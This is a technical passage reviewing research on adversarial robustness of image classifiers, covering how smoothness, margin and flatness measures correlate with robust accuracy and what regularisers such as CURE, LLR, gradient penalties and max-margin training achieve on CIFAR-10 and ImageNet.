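Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, measures how well two columns agree. A pair of networks agrees if the one with the higher value in the first column also has the higher value in the second. τ is the number of pairs that agree minus the number that disagree, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 when the two rankings are the same and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The four networks form six pairs. In all six, the smoother network has higher robust test accuracy, so τ between those two columns is −1. For the gap between training and test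 robustness and robust test accuracy, five pairs agree and one disagrees, so τ is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. In this small sample, a larger gap goes with more robustness on test images.

Across all ten networks, τ between the Lipschitz constant and robust test accuracy is −0.47, which agrees with Yang and colleagues' conclusion that the most robust methods also produce the smoothest networks. But the correlation comes from the difference between the seven adversarially trained networks and the other three. Among the seven alone, τ is 0.05. It is −0.24 on a subset of ImageNet. On MNIST, it is −0.81 for a larger network and 0.33 for a smaller one, where the smoothest of the seven was also the least robust. Seven networks are too few for a reliable estimate, but these results give little reason to think that smoothness explains why one adversarially trained network is more robust than another.

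### Ranking 1,344 networks

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, did this on a much larger scale, with 1,344 CIFAR-10 networks and a budget of 8/255. They varied eight training choices:

- the architecture (ResNet-18 or one of two larger networks)
- the method (ordinary training, adversarial training, TRADES, or another variant called MART)
- the number of attack steps (1 or 10)
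- the optimiser (with or without adversarial weight perturbation)
- the batch size (32, 64, 128 or 256)
- data augmentation, extra data and early stopping (each on or off)

Ordinary training has no attack steps to vary. The total comes to 1,344 networks only if 192 of them, one in seven, had ordinary training.

The study computed 17 measures for each network on the training images, and eight of these on attacked copies of the images as well. It then correlated each measure with the robust generalisation gap, which is robust accuracy on training images minus robust accuracy on test images. The gap ranged from 0 to 70 percentage points. Some networks classified every attacked training image correctly, but none exceeded 65% accuracy on attacked test images.

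The probability margin is the probability of the correct class minus the highest probability among the others. The average margin on attacked training images correlated with the gap at τ = 0.79, so in about nine out of ten pairs of networks, the one with the larger margin also had the larger gap. The norm of the input gradient had a τ of −0.42, and most measures of flatness had a τ close to zero. Kim and colleagues concluded that increasing the margin beyond a certain point harms robust generalisation, and that flatness is a poor indicator of it.

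The first conclusion is weaker evidence against the margin explanation than it seems, because it concerns the probability margin rather than the distance to the decision boundary. A network can have a large probability margin at an image and still change its prediction a short distance away. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) proves that neither a large output margin nor a low loss at a single point limits the local Lipschitz constant there. The probability margin is more informative on attacked images, but there it is close to a measure of robust training accuracy, since it is positive exactly when the network classifies the attacked image correctly.

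Robust training accuracy is also one of the two terms in the gap. A network with no robustness scores zero on attacked training and test images, so it has no gap. A network that fits every attacked training image has a gap of at least 35 points if its robust test accuracy cannot exceed 65%. This margin and the gap will therefore almost certainly correlate strongly, whatever makes networks robust.

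### Robust accuracy instead of the gap

Kim and colleagues also correlated their measures with robust accuracy on test images, which an explanation of adversarial training has to account for. The table compares the results. The middle column includes only networks with an average loss of at most 1.5 on attacked training images, which excludes those with little robustness. Higher sharpness means less flatness.

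| Measure on training images | τ with gap, all networks | τ with gap, low attacked loss | τ with robust test accuracy, all networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability margin, attacked images | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Probability margin, unaltered images | 0.24 | 0.63 | −0.14 |
| Boundary thickness | −0.02 | −0.50 | 0.32 |
| Local Lipschitz constant | −0.23 | 0.04 | −0.40 |
| Input-gradient norm, unaltered images | −0.42 | −0.63 | −0.17 |
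| Sharpness, unaltered images | −0.07 | −0.26 | 0.18 |
| Sharpness, attacked images, worst weight change | −0.22 | 0.02 | −0.22 |
| Sharpness, attacked images, random weight changes | −0.36 | −0.15 | −0.42 |

A larger probability margin on attacked training images goes with a larger gap and also with higher robust accuracy on test images, so choosing the network with the smaller gap would often mean choosing the less robust one. A scatter plot better supports the claim about a "certain point". In it, the networks with high test robustness have attacked training losses between 0.5 and 1.0, and below that range the gap keeps growing, a sign of robust overfitting. A rank correlation cannot detect such an optimum because it only measures whether two quantities tend to rise together.

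The gap is much easier to predict than robust test accuracy. For networks with a low attacked loss, Kim and colleagues ran regressions that combined that loss with one other measure at a time, and these explained between 86% and 91% of the variation in the gap. Similar regressions explained between 4% and 48% of the variation in robust test accuracy.

The results for the input gradient also depend on whether networks are judged by the gap or by robust accuracy. Larger gradients go with a smaller gap, which taken alone would count against the smoothness explanation, but they also go with slightly lower robust accuracy. The correlation with the gap may arise partly because a network that has memorised its training images has tiny loss gradients on those images, even if it isn't smooth elsewhere. Memorisation can't be the whole explanation, because when Kim and colleagues compared only networks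 with nearly equal attacked training loss, the gradient still had an average τ of −0.35 with the gap, the strongest correlation of any measure.

Kim and colleagues note that the Lipschitz constant, which is measured over the whole region an attacker can reach, correlates more strongly with robust accuracy than with the generalisation gap. They found no sign that smoothness itself worsens generalisation, a possibility Yang and colleagues had raised.

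The correlation between flatness and robustness depends on whether the loss is measured on unaltered or attacked images. On unaltered images, the sharper of two networks is slightly more likely to be the more robust one, contrary to the idea that a flat loss on these images protects against attacks. On attacked images, flatter networks tend to have higher robust accuracy, as expected. This correlation is moderate when flatness is measured under random weight changes, as in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*.

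Another flatness measure correlates with robust accuracy (τ = 0.61), but mostly because it separates networks with some robustness from networks with none. The measure is the inverse of the largest random weight noise that raises the error on attacked images by less than 0.1. A non-robust network already misclassifies nearly all those images, so its error can barely rise, and it counts as extremely flat. Kim and colleagues describe high values of this measure as flat, but by their formula high values mean sharp.

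### Correlations that depend on the mix of networks

Simpson's paradox is a trend that holds within each of several groups but disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. Kim and colleagues warn that it affects studies like theirs, and boundary thickness is their clearest case. Boundary thickness is the length of the part of the straight line from an image to an adversarial example where the original class leads by a probability of between 0 and 0.75. Its inventors tested only networks trained with standard adversarial training and reported that thicker boundaries go with smaller gaps. Kim and colleagues also found a strong correlation for that method, but it disappeared when they combined all four methods.

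The problem extends beyond CIFAR-10. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) reports that correlations found among adversarially trained models can be weaker, stronger or reversed among models trained in other ways. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) does not compute a single τ over all its models, because large differences in architecture or training settings can dominate the result.

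A common remedy is to compute τ within small groups of networks that differ in a single training choice, then average over the groups. Kim and colleagues tried this and found very large standard deviations. When only the number of attack steps varied, for instance, the average τ between the attacked probability margin and the gap was 0.84, with a standard deviation of 0.55. They attribute the variance to the gap's sensitivity to the training setup.

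Much of the reported spread comes from the small size of the groups. Five of the eight choices have only two settings, so each of their groups contains two networks and its τ can only be 1, −1 or, in a tie, 0. If every τ is 1 or −1 and the average is 0.84, the standard deviation must be about 0.54. The spread is therefore weak evidence about whether the measure is reliable.

They instead hold one choice fixed, compute τ over the networks that share each setting of it, and average the results. With the training method fixed, the Lipschitz constant's τ with robust accuracy is −0.45, about the same as before. The noise-tolerance measure's τ drops from 0.61 to 0.29, as expected if the measure mainly separates robust networks from non-robust ones. The Lipschitz result is moderately good evidence for smoothness, but each group still mixes architectures, data sets, stopping rules and numbers of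 attack steps. One-step training sometimes produces networks with no robustness to PGD, so even within one method the correlation may partly reflect the difference between robust and non-robust networks.

The choice of attack adds some uncertainty. Kim and colleagues measured robustness with ten-step PGD because running AutoAttack on every network would have taken at least a year on their six graphics processors. On 30 networks from RobustBench, the gaps under the two attacks were almost linearly related, with two exceptions. One was Ding and colleagues' network, trained to maximise margins. PGD may therefore be least reliable for networks built to test the margin explanation.

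They also computed their measures for more than 100 RobustBench models, covering CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The probability margins and the input-gradient norm again correlated with the gap on all three data sets. Those models include newer architectures and some trained on synthetic data, so the pattern is not limited to the original grid. However, the target was still the gap, and missing details about how each model was trained limited further analysis.

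### Measures based on the weights

The weight-curvature index, which Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Understanding Adversarially Robust Generalization via Weight-Curvature Index*, proposed as a better indicator of the gap, combines flatness with the size of the weights:

$$\text{WCI} = \sum_k \sqrt{\|W_k\|_F^2\;\mathrm{Tr}(H_k)}.$$

Here $W_k$ contains the weights of layer $k$, $\|W_k\|_F^2$ is the sum of their squares, and $\mathrm{Tr}(H_k)$ is the sum of the second derivatives of the attacked training loss with respect to each weight. Doubling a layer's weights without changing the network's predictions divides these second derivatives by 4, so the index stays the same.

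The formula comes from a PAC-Bayes bound, a type of guarantee that replaces the trained weights with random weights spread around them. A wider spread lowers one term of the bound, proportional to $\|W_k\|_F^2/\sigma_k^2$, where $\sigma_k$ is the width of the spread in layer $k$. It raises another, $\mathrm{Tr}(H_k)\,\sigma_k^2$, because the loss curves upwards around the trained weights. Choosing the width that minimises the sum of these terms produces the square root in the index. Xu and Zhang leave out a further term of the bound, arguing that it should shrink along with the curvature term. Because of this omission, a low index does not by itself guarantee a small gap.

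Their evidence also differs from a ranking of many networks because they followed individual networks through 200 epochs of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. The index rose and fell with the gap, but this is weak evidence that one explains the other, because many quantities change when the learning rate drops at epoch 100 and overfitting begins.

Xu and Zhang did try an intervention, lowering the learning rate whenever the index exceeded a threshold. Final robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 46.35% to 52.98%, while the best accuracy during training rose only from 53.04% to 53.80%, so the method mainly prevented a late decline in accuracy. It worked about equally well with thresholds from 10 to 100, which suggests that the smaller learning rate may matter more than the exact value of the index.

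Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position: Many Generalization Measures for Deep Learning Are Fragile*, raise a more general objection to measures computed from trained weights. They found that such measures can change greatly after minor changes to training settings that barely affect test error. One example is the path norm, which is computed by squaring all the weights, feeding in an image of ones and adding up the logits. For a ResNet-50 trained on small sets of clothing pictures, lowering the Adam optimiser's learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 raised this norm from about 0.1 to at least 100,000. In Kim and colleagues' study, the path norm was one of the better predictors of the gap among networks with a low attacked loss, with a τ of 0.63. But all their networks used the same basic optimiser and learning-rate schedule, so the study could not have shown whether the norm was sensitive to these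 settings.

Zhang and Louis took pairs of networks whose test errors differed by at most one percentage point and calculated the factor by which each measure typically differed within a pair. The factor was 1.2 for a measure based on the inverse of the logit margin on training images, 1.5 for a flatness measure, and 2.9 for the path norm. The number of parameters did not vary at all, but it predicts generalisation poorly, so stability alone does not make a measure a good explanation.

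Zhang and Louis also proved that, in networks whose outputs don't depend on the overall scale of the weights, two training schedules can produce the same function at every step while their weights grow to very different sizes. No measure that differs between two such runs can explain how the function behaves. This rules out raw weight norms, but not margins or input smoothness, which depend only on the function. It also doesn't rule out the weight-curvature index, because the change in curvature cancels the change in scale. Zhang and Louis used ordinary training in all their experiments, so it is still unknown how fragile these measures are under adversarial training.

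### What a correlation can rule out

None of the measures in Kim and colleagues' study puts nearly every pair of networks in the right order of robustness, as a property that determined robustness by itself would. The Lipschitz constant has a τ of −0.40, which means that, leaving ties aside, the smoother network is less robust in about 30% of pairs. Smoothness on the training images may contribute to robustness, but other differences between the networks must matter too. Flatness of the ordinary loss predicts robustness less well, since the flatter network is less robust in about 59% of pairs. Flatness is therefore unlikely to explain the large difference between adversarially trained and ordinary networks, although flattening the loss could still help a little if nothing else changed.

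A property that correlates with robustness might still be a by-product of whatever causes robustness, as in comparisons of two networks. Training more networks with the same methods would estimate the correlation more precisely but would not show whether the property causes robustness. None of the 17 measures records which features a network uses or how much they overlap, so Kim and colleagues' results cannot test feature suppression or superposition.

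## Imposing smoothness or margin without adversarial training

To test whether smoothness or wide margins make a network robust, researchers add a penalty to the ordinary loss that gives the network one of these properties, then attack the trained network. The results can mislead if the penalty masks gradients, so the network needs testing with attacks as strong as AutoAttack. They can also mislead if the penalty depends on perturbed images found by an attack, because the method then partly repeats adversarial training.

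### Curvature before and after adversarial fine-tuning

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, who regard low curvature as the cause of robustness, first measured how much adversarial examples change it. They took an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 and trained it further on adversarial examples from DeepFool, for 20 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 10 on SVHN. Starting from a finished network made it easier to isolate the effect of the adversarial examples. They then estimated the eigenvalues of the Hessian at 100 test images. The full matrix has 3,072 rows and columns, but its product with any direction $z$ needs only two gradients:

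$$Hz \approx \frac{\nabla\ell(x+hz) - \nabla\ell(x)}{h}.$$

In the original networks, a few eigenvalues were large and the rest were close to zero. Fine-tuning made the large ones much smaller on both data sets.

Low curvature also makes a one-step attack nearly as effective as a multi-step one. At a budget of 4/255, the original CIFAR-10 network kept 38.0% accuracy under a one-step attack and 0.2% under twenty-step PGD, while the fine-tuned network kept 61.0% and 56.9%. When the gradient hardly changes within the budget, the first step already moves in nearly the worst direction, so nineteen more steps reduce accuracy only a little further.

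### How curvature limits the margin

To connect curvature with robustness, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues assumed that the loss near an image is quadratic. Let $c$ be the amount by which the loss must rise before the network misclassifies the image, $\|g\|$ the length of the gradient, and $\nu$ the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. A perturbation of length $r$ raises the loss by at most $\|g\|r + \tfrac{1}{2}\nu r^2$. Setting this equal to $c$ and solving for $r$ gives a lower bound on the shortest perturbation $r^*$ that fools the network:

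$$\|r^*\| \;\ge\; \frac{\|g\|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|^2}}-1\right).$$

Suppose the gradient has length 1 and the loss must rise by 1. With no curvature, the loss rises by at most 1 per unit of distance, so the bound is 1. With a curvature of 4, the equation becomes $r + 2r^2 = 1$, and the bound falls to 0.5.

An attacker who moves in the direction of greatest curvature gives an upper bound. It has the same form as the lower bound, with $\|g\|$ replaced by the component of the gradient in that direction. The two bounds are close if the gradient already points that way. Fine-tuning also improved this alignment, raising the average cosine between the two directions on CIFAR-10 from 0.43 to 0.90. At a cosine of 0.90, the upper bound in the example is 0.52, so the margin is known almost exactly.

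By the same formula, reducing the gradient helps little when curvature is high. With no curvature, halving the gradient doubles the bound from 1 to 2. With a curvature of 4, halving it raises the bound only from 0.50 to 0.59, and even a gradient of zero would raise it only to 0.71. But adversarial training could also widen margins by reducing the gradient or by lowering the loss at the image, which increases $c$, so the formula alone doesn't establish that curvature is what matters in practice.

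### A penalty on curvature

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore built a penalty that lowers curvature directly, which they call CURE. A natural choice is the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which equals the average of $\|Hz\|^2$ over random directions $z$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. The two-gradient formula makes each term affordable. Most random directions have almost no curvature, however, so an average over a few of them would be a poor guide. CURE instead uses one direction that is likely to be highly curved, the sign of the gradient, rescaled to length 1. The penalty is

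$$\left\|\nabla\ell(x+hz)-\nabla\ell(x)\right\|^2, \qquad z = \frac{\mathrm{sign}(\nabla\ell(x))}{\|\mathrm{sign}(\nabla\ell(x))\|_2},$$

and training minimises the ordinary loss plus a multiple of it. The penalty takes two backward passes to compute, compared with around ten for a strong attack. Twenty epochs of CURE, starting from ordinarily trained networks, gave these results on CIFAR-10 under twenty-step PGD at 8/255.

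| Training | Unaltered images, ResNet-18 | Unaltered images, WideResNet-28-10 | Under attack, ResNet-18 | Under attack, WideResNet-28-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 94.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CURE | 81.2% | 83.1% | 36.3% | 41.4% |
| Adversarial | 79.4% | 87.3% | 43.7% | 45.8% |

On SVHN at 12/255, CURE reached 28.4%, against a published figure of 33% for adversarial training.

CURE's robustness holds up under further attacks. Extending PGD to a hundred steps lowered the WideResNet's accuracy only from 41.4% to 41.1%, and a gradient-free attack was less effective than PGD. Croce and Hein later ran AutoAttack on the two CURE networks, and accuracy fell by 2.9 points to 38.50% for the WideResNet and by 2.6 points to 33.70% for the other. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues lost a similar three points and kept 44.04%, about 5.5 points more than the CURE WideResNet.

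Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues guessed that the remaining gap came from effects beyond second order or from a poor choice of settings. Settings mattered a great deal. When Qin and colleagues retrained CURE with a different learning-rate schedule and with softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, its accuracy under their strongest attack was 45.43%, compared with 37.57% for the published CURE network they tested. Adversarial training with the same architecture and activation reached 48.79%, just over three points higher than the retrained CURE network.

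CURE does not isolate the effect of curvature. The network can reduce the penalty by shrinking both gradients, without reducing the difference between them relative to their size. The penalty also uses a perturbed image, $x+hz$, which lies in the direction of a one-step attack. How closely this image resembles an attack depends on $h$, which was 1.5 for CIFAR-10. On the paper's stated pixel scale of 0 to 255, this changes each pixel value by a negligible 0.03. On a scale of 0 to 1, it would change each value by about 7 levels out of 255, almost the full attack budget, which fits better with the stated aim of measuring curvature over distances that matter to an attacker.

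Even on that reading, CURE differs from one-step adversarial training. It trains the network to have similar loss gradients at the original and perturbed images, without training it to classify the perturbed image correctly. Training on the loss at such perturbed images often gives no robustness to PGD, so the comparison of gradients must contribute to CURE's robustness.

### Penalising departures from a straight line

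Local linearity regularisation (LLR), the method of Qin and colleagues, controls the loss over the whole budget instead of at one nearby point. It uses their measure $\gamma(\epsilon,x)$, the largest error that a straight-line forecast of the loss makes anywhere within the budget. The training objective is

$$\ell(x) + \lambda\,\gamma(\epsilon,x) + \mu\left|\delta_{\mathrm{LLR}}\cdot\nabla_x\ell(x)\right|,$$

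where $\delta_{\mathrm{LLR}}$ is the perturbation at which the forecast is most wrong, and $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are adjustable weights. The last term penalises a steep slope in that direction. It may not be essential, because cross-entropy is a curved function of the logits: a perturbation that moves the logits far usually bends the loss as well. Qin and colleagues show that, approximately, the forecast rise $|\delta\cdot\nabla_x\ell|$ cannot exceed $\sqrt{2\gamma/p_y}$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct label. With $p_y = 0.9$ and γ = 0.05, for example, it can be at most about 0.33.

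On CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, a WideResNet-40-8 trained with LLR kept 52.81% accuracy under an attack that tried each wrong class in turn. An adversarially trained network with the same architecture and softplus units kept 49.79%. Under a weaker attack, the LLR network had kept 54.95% and the adversarially trained one 55.26%, so the adversarially trained network had looked more robust than it was. Croce and Hein later tested 49 models with AutoAttack, and the LLR network, at 52.84%, was the only one whose published accuracy the attack did not lower.

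On ImageNet at 4/255, LLR kept 47.0% accuracy under attack, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training, and it trained in 7 hours instead of 36 on the same hardware. The accuracy comparison used 1,000 test images and left out the attack that targets every wrong class in turn, which would have taken days. At 16/255, both methods kept about 6% accuracy under attack, but LLR classified only 51.2% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 64.1% for adversarial training.

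LLR's better results suggest that smoothness is more than a by-product of adversarial training, but they are weaker evidence because LLR also searches for a worst-case point. It looks for the perturbation at which the loss differs most from its linear approximation, whereas adversarial training looks for the one that raises the loss most. The penalty then includes the loss at that point, computed with the true label. Whenever this loss is above the linear approximation, the network can reduce the penalty by assigning the true label a higher probability on the perturbed image, which adversarial training also trains it to do.

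A comparison with very short searches gives some idea of how much the penalty itself contributes. Qin and colleagues gave each method two steps of PGD per update and dropped the slope term from LLR. Under their strongest attack, adversarial training had 0% accuracy and LLR had 44.5%. Both methods used about the same compute to find perturbed images, so access to such images cannot explain the difference. Penalising nonlinearity at those images made the network robust when lowering the loss there did not.

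### Penalising the gradient on unaltered images

A penalty on the input gradient needs no perturbed images, which makes it the cleanest of these tests. For years it also looked like the least successful, since networks trained this way were much less robust than adversarially trained ones on large data sets. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba revived it with a Swin Transformer, a modern image classifier. Their objective is

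$$0.8\,\ell(x) + 1.2\,\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\,\|\nabla_x\ell(x)\|_1,$$

with ε = 4/255 and σ = 0.225, a constant that converts the budget to the scale of the network's inputs. Apart from an overall factor of 0.8, this is what adversarial training would minimise at a budget of 6/255 if the loss were a straight line.

On ImageNet, this network classified 77.78% of unaltered images correctly and 51.58% under AutoAttack at 4/255. A Swin Transformer adversarially trained with three-step PGD scored 77.20% and 56.12%. The gradient penalty achieved 92% of that robust accuracy with about 60% of the computation and without training on perturbed images. The gap in robust accuracy grew from 0.4 points at 1/255 to 1.2 at 2/255 and 4.5 at 4/255. It should grow like this if the gradient at an image describes the loss less accurately farther from that image.

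Earlier attempts may have failed because of their activation functions. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained three versions of a ResNet-50 both ways, one with ReLU and two with the smooth functions GeLU and SiLU.

| Training | Activation | Unaltered images | AutoAttack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% |
| Gradient penalty | GeLU | 60.34% | 30.00% |
| Gradient penalty | SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% |
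| Adversarial | ReLU | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| Adversarial | GeLU | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| Adversarial | SiLU | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Switching from ReLU to GeLU improved robustness by one point with adversarial training and by 23 points with the gradient penalty. A ReLU network's gradient jumps at the borders between its linear regions, so gradient descent works poorly on a penalty computed from it. The ReLU network trained with this penalty classified even unaltered images poorly. Its low robustness therefore reflects a failure to learn and is not evidence that small gradients are useless. Older negative results with ReLU networks should count for less for the same reason.

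The two kinds of robust network still differ. The adversarially trained Swin Transformer has large gradients on most of the unaltered images it misclassifies, while the penalised network has small gradients on many of them. Adversarial training also makes more individual gradient entries almost exactly zero, mainly in the green channel. Doubling the penalty on green did not help, so this difference probably does not explain the remaining gap in robustness.

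### Recent attempts to close the gap

Regularisers from 2025 and 2026 that use no attacked images have done little to close the gap at standard budgets. The most unusual of them uses neither attacks nor input gradients. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, start from the fact that a ReLU layer sets the negative part of its input to zero, which is the same as removing the direction of that negative part from the signal. They multiply this direction back through the weight matrices of the earlier layers to get a direction in the space of images. A network with $L$ layers of weights yields $L-1$ such directions for each image, and the regulariser penalises the network's response along them.

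Those few directions matter to an attacker. On MNIST, removing them from adversarial perturbations cut the attack's success rate from 28.01% to 9.20%, while removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 25.42%. The trained networks matched forty-step adversarial training for ℓ2 budgets of up to 1.2% of an image's length, and three-step training up to 2%, but fell behind at larger budgets. A typical MNIST digit has a length of about 9, so 2% is roughly 0.2, a tenth of the budget that Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used on the same data. The network is nearly linear within so small a distance, so a penalty on slopes should work best there.

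Other recent results are weaker evidence. A smoothness penalty in *Layer-wise Derivative Controlled Networks* (2026) raised accuracy under ten-step PGD at 8/255 by only about one point. You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, obtained larger gains by replacing the attacked loss with an upper bound on it,

$$\ell(x) + \Delta f\cdot\nabla_f\,\ell(x) + \tfrac14\|\Delta f\|_2^2,$$

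where $\Delta f$ is the change in the logits under attack and $\nabla_f\,\ell$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits. They attribute the gains to a smoother loss, and their measurements do show one. But every update still uses an attacked image, so the experiment cannot separate smoothness from adversarial training.

### Maximising the margin directly

Penalties can also target the margin, the distance from an image to its nearest misclassified point. This is difficult because finding that point requires a search, and the result changes whenever the weights do. Ding and colleagues proved that gradient descent can still increase the margin by lowering the loss at the nearest misclassified point. Along the line from the image to that point, the loss reaches the level at which the prediction changes. A weight update that lowers the loss there moves the point where the prediction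 changes further from the image.

Their method, max-margin adversarial (MMA) training, applies this to every correctly classified image whose margin is below a chosen limit. It runs PGD to find a promising direction, then uses binary search along that direction to locate the boundary. For misclassified images, it uses the ordinary loss. Ding and colleagues also added the ordinary loss on all images, because training on the margin alone made the loss so flat that it was hard to find the boundary with PGD.

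MMA training is thus adversarial training with a separate budget for each image. The same theory also describes how a fixed budget affects the margin. If training uses the logit margin as its loss and the budget equals an image's margin, each successful update widens that margin. With a smaller budget, the update raises a lower bound on the margin, but there is no such guarantee with a larger one. Ding and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 24/255. Standard adversarial training at that budget reached only 10.90% accuracy on unaltered images, about what guessing would give. When they raised the budget gradually from zero over the first 50 epochs, accuracy was 58.36% on unaltered images and 41.13% under attack at 8/255.

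Giving each example its own budget helped only slightly. At 8/255, MMA training kept 47.18% accuracy, against 46.47% for adversarial training. The gap was wider at 16/255, 18.91% against 12.33%, but the comparison network had trained only at 8/255. AutoAttack later cut MMA's accuracy at 8/255 to 41.44%, below the 44.04% of Mądry and colleagues' network. Most of the drop came from an attack aimed at particular wrong classes, which left 41.74%, while the improved PGD attack on the cross-entropy loss left 50.12%. So the evidence does not favour maximising each example's margin over training at one fixed budget.

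Elsayed and colleagues' large-margin loss avoids the search by estimating the margin as the logit gap divided by the norm of the gap's gradient. It penalises images whose estimated margin is too small. Xu and colleagues' method, DyART, finds the boundary with the attack FAB, which repeats this kind of estimate several times. DyART penalises the smallest margins most heavily. Brooks and colleagues added DyART's components to Elsayed and colleagues' method one at a time, using a VGG-16, an older convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. In the table, APGD-CE is the part of AutoAttack that runs PGD on the cross-entropy loss, and "warm-up" is a period of ordinary training before the margin penalty begins.

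| Training | Unaltered images | APGD-CE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.24% | 0% | 0% |
| Elsayed's loss | 87.35% | 14.29% | 0% |
| with warm-up | 86.44% | 27.64% | 0% |
| with warm-up and exponential penalty | 83.60% | 49.26% | 0.13% |
| with FAB | 85.24% | 5.40% | 0% |
| with FAB and a softened boundary | 85.26% | 25.70% | 0% |
| DyART | 72.81% | 33.52% | 33.24% |

Brooks and colleagues conclude that warm-up and the exponential penalty greatly improve robustness. The AutoAttack results contradict this. The fall from 49.26% to 0.13% is severe gradient masking, which may come from the way Elsayed's loss updates the weights. To save computation, the loss treats the gradient norm in the denominator as a constant. The update can then raise the estimated margin only by enlarging the logit gap, even if the gradient grows in proportion and the boundary doesn't move. Very large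 logit gaps are enough to mask the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. Brooks and colleagues also chose the networks in the table by their APGD-CE accuracy on validation images, which favours networks that mask gradients.

They think DyART stands out because it accurately computes the gradient of the margin with respect to the weights. This agrees with Ding and colleagues' theorem, but the study did not test a version of Elsayed's loss with only this gradient corrected. Replacing the margin estimate with FAB's more accurate one did not help on its own. The comparison also lacks an adversarially trained VGG-16, so we can't tell from it whether DyART's 33.24% is good for this architecture.

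These experiments do not cleanly test the margin explanation. Elsayed's loss needs no attack during training, but it apparently did not move the boundary far enough to make networks robust. MMA training and DyART did make networks robust, but both find the nearest adversarial example before they update the weights. Ding and colleagues mention an exception, a 2018 method by Croce and colleagues that enlarges the linear region around each image so that the image's margin can be computed exactly. It has worked only for small perturbations.

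### What else a smoothness penalty changes

Smoothness has been tested more fairly, and the gradient penalty comes close enough to adversarial training to show that a network can become robust without training on attacked images. It is harder to show that smoothness alone was responsible. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, a network trained with a gradient penalty was nearly as smooth as an adversarially trained one but less than half as robust. Their measure of smoothness ignores the gap between the correct class's logit and the others, and a smooth network is still easy to fool if that gap is small.

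Reducing curvature further in adversarially trained networks doesn't seem to add robustness either. In *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021) adversarially trained ResNet-18s that differed only in their activation function. Among the smooth functions, those with a lower maximum second derivative gave the loss lower curvature with respect to the inputs. On CIFAR-10, the gap between training and test robustness was 33 points with ReLU but only 7 with SiLU, the smooth function with the lowest curvature. Yet the best robust accuracy during training was slightly lower with SiLU (49.41%) than with ReLU (51.06%). The gap narrowed almost entirely because the SiLU network fit the attacked training images less well.

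A smoothness penalty may also work by changing which features the network uses. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured the correlation between the size of the gradient at each pixel and the strength of the image's edges there. In the ordinary Swin Transformer it was −0.45, so the network was more sensitive in flat areas than at edges. With the gradient penalty it was +0.56, the same as after adversarial training. The penalty limits only the total size of the gradient, not where in the image it is large, but it still shifted the network's sensitivity toward edges.

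Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues then imposed this pattern by itself. They trained a network on unaltered images with a penalty that aligned the gradient of a likely class's logit with the image's edges but didn't limit the gradient's size. The network classified 76.80% of unaltered images correctly and 35.02% under AutoAttack at 4/255, more than 60% of the accuracy under attack that adversarial training achieved. They take this as evidence that gradients resembling the image cause robustness. But if the alignment also shrank the gradients, smoothness could explain part of the gain.

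There is a theoretical reason to expect smoothness and feature choice to change together. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, studied networks with one hidden ReLU layer. For some loss functions, adversarial training is the same as ordinary training plus a penalty on how much the output can vary within the budget. They used this penalised form and let the amount of data and the number of neurons grow while the budget and the weight penalty shrank to zero. In that limit, training selects from the most accurate classifiers one that minimises

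$$\int \|\nabla f(x)\|_1\,d\mu(x) + \alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal B}.$$

For ℓ∞ attacks, the integral is the average ℓ1 norm of the input gradient over the data, and $[f]_{\mathcal B}$ measures how large the network's weights have to be to represent $f$. An ℓ1 penalty favours gradients with many zero entries, so the selected classifier tends to respond to few pixels.

In the linear example with one strong feature and 100 weak ones, lowering the gradient relative to the score meant relying on the strong feature. A gradient penalty can therefore select features, even though it isn't defined in terms of them. In a deep network, the penalty could likewise make the loss smoother by suppressing fragile patterns, in which case smoothness and feature suppression would describe the same change.

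## Flatness in the space of weights

A gradient penalty limits how much the loss changes when the image changes and the weights stay fixed. Flatness in the space of weights means that the loss changes little when the weights change and the images stay fixed. Some arguments derive one property from the other with a line of algebra that is valid only for one image at a time.

### How moving an image resembles moving the weights

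If the first layer multiplies the image $x$ by a matrix $W$, the weight change that imitates an attack δ on that image is, as before, $V = W\delta x^\top/\|x\|_2^2$. Its size satisfies

$$\frac{\|V\|_F}{\|W\|_F} \le \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\|x\|_2}.$$

A typical CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 30 when pixel values run from 0 to 1, and an attack at 8/255 has a length of at most 1.74. Changing the first layer's weights by 6% or less can therefore have the same effect as the attack. However, a network whose loss tolerates such weight changes does not necessarily tolerate the attack.

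That doesn't follow, because each image needs a different $V$. Convolution weakens the link further because it reuses the same weights at every position. The first layer of a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 usually has 64 filters with 27 weights each, or 1,728 weights in all. An attacker can adjust 3,072 pixel values separately, so no change to those weights can reproduce most attacks exactly.

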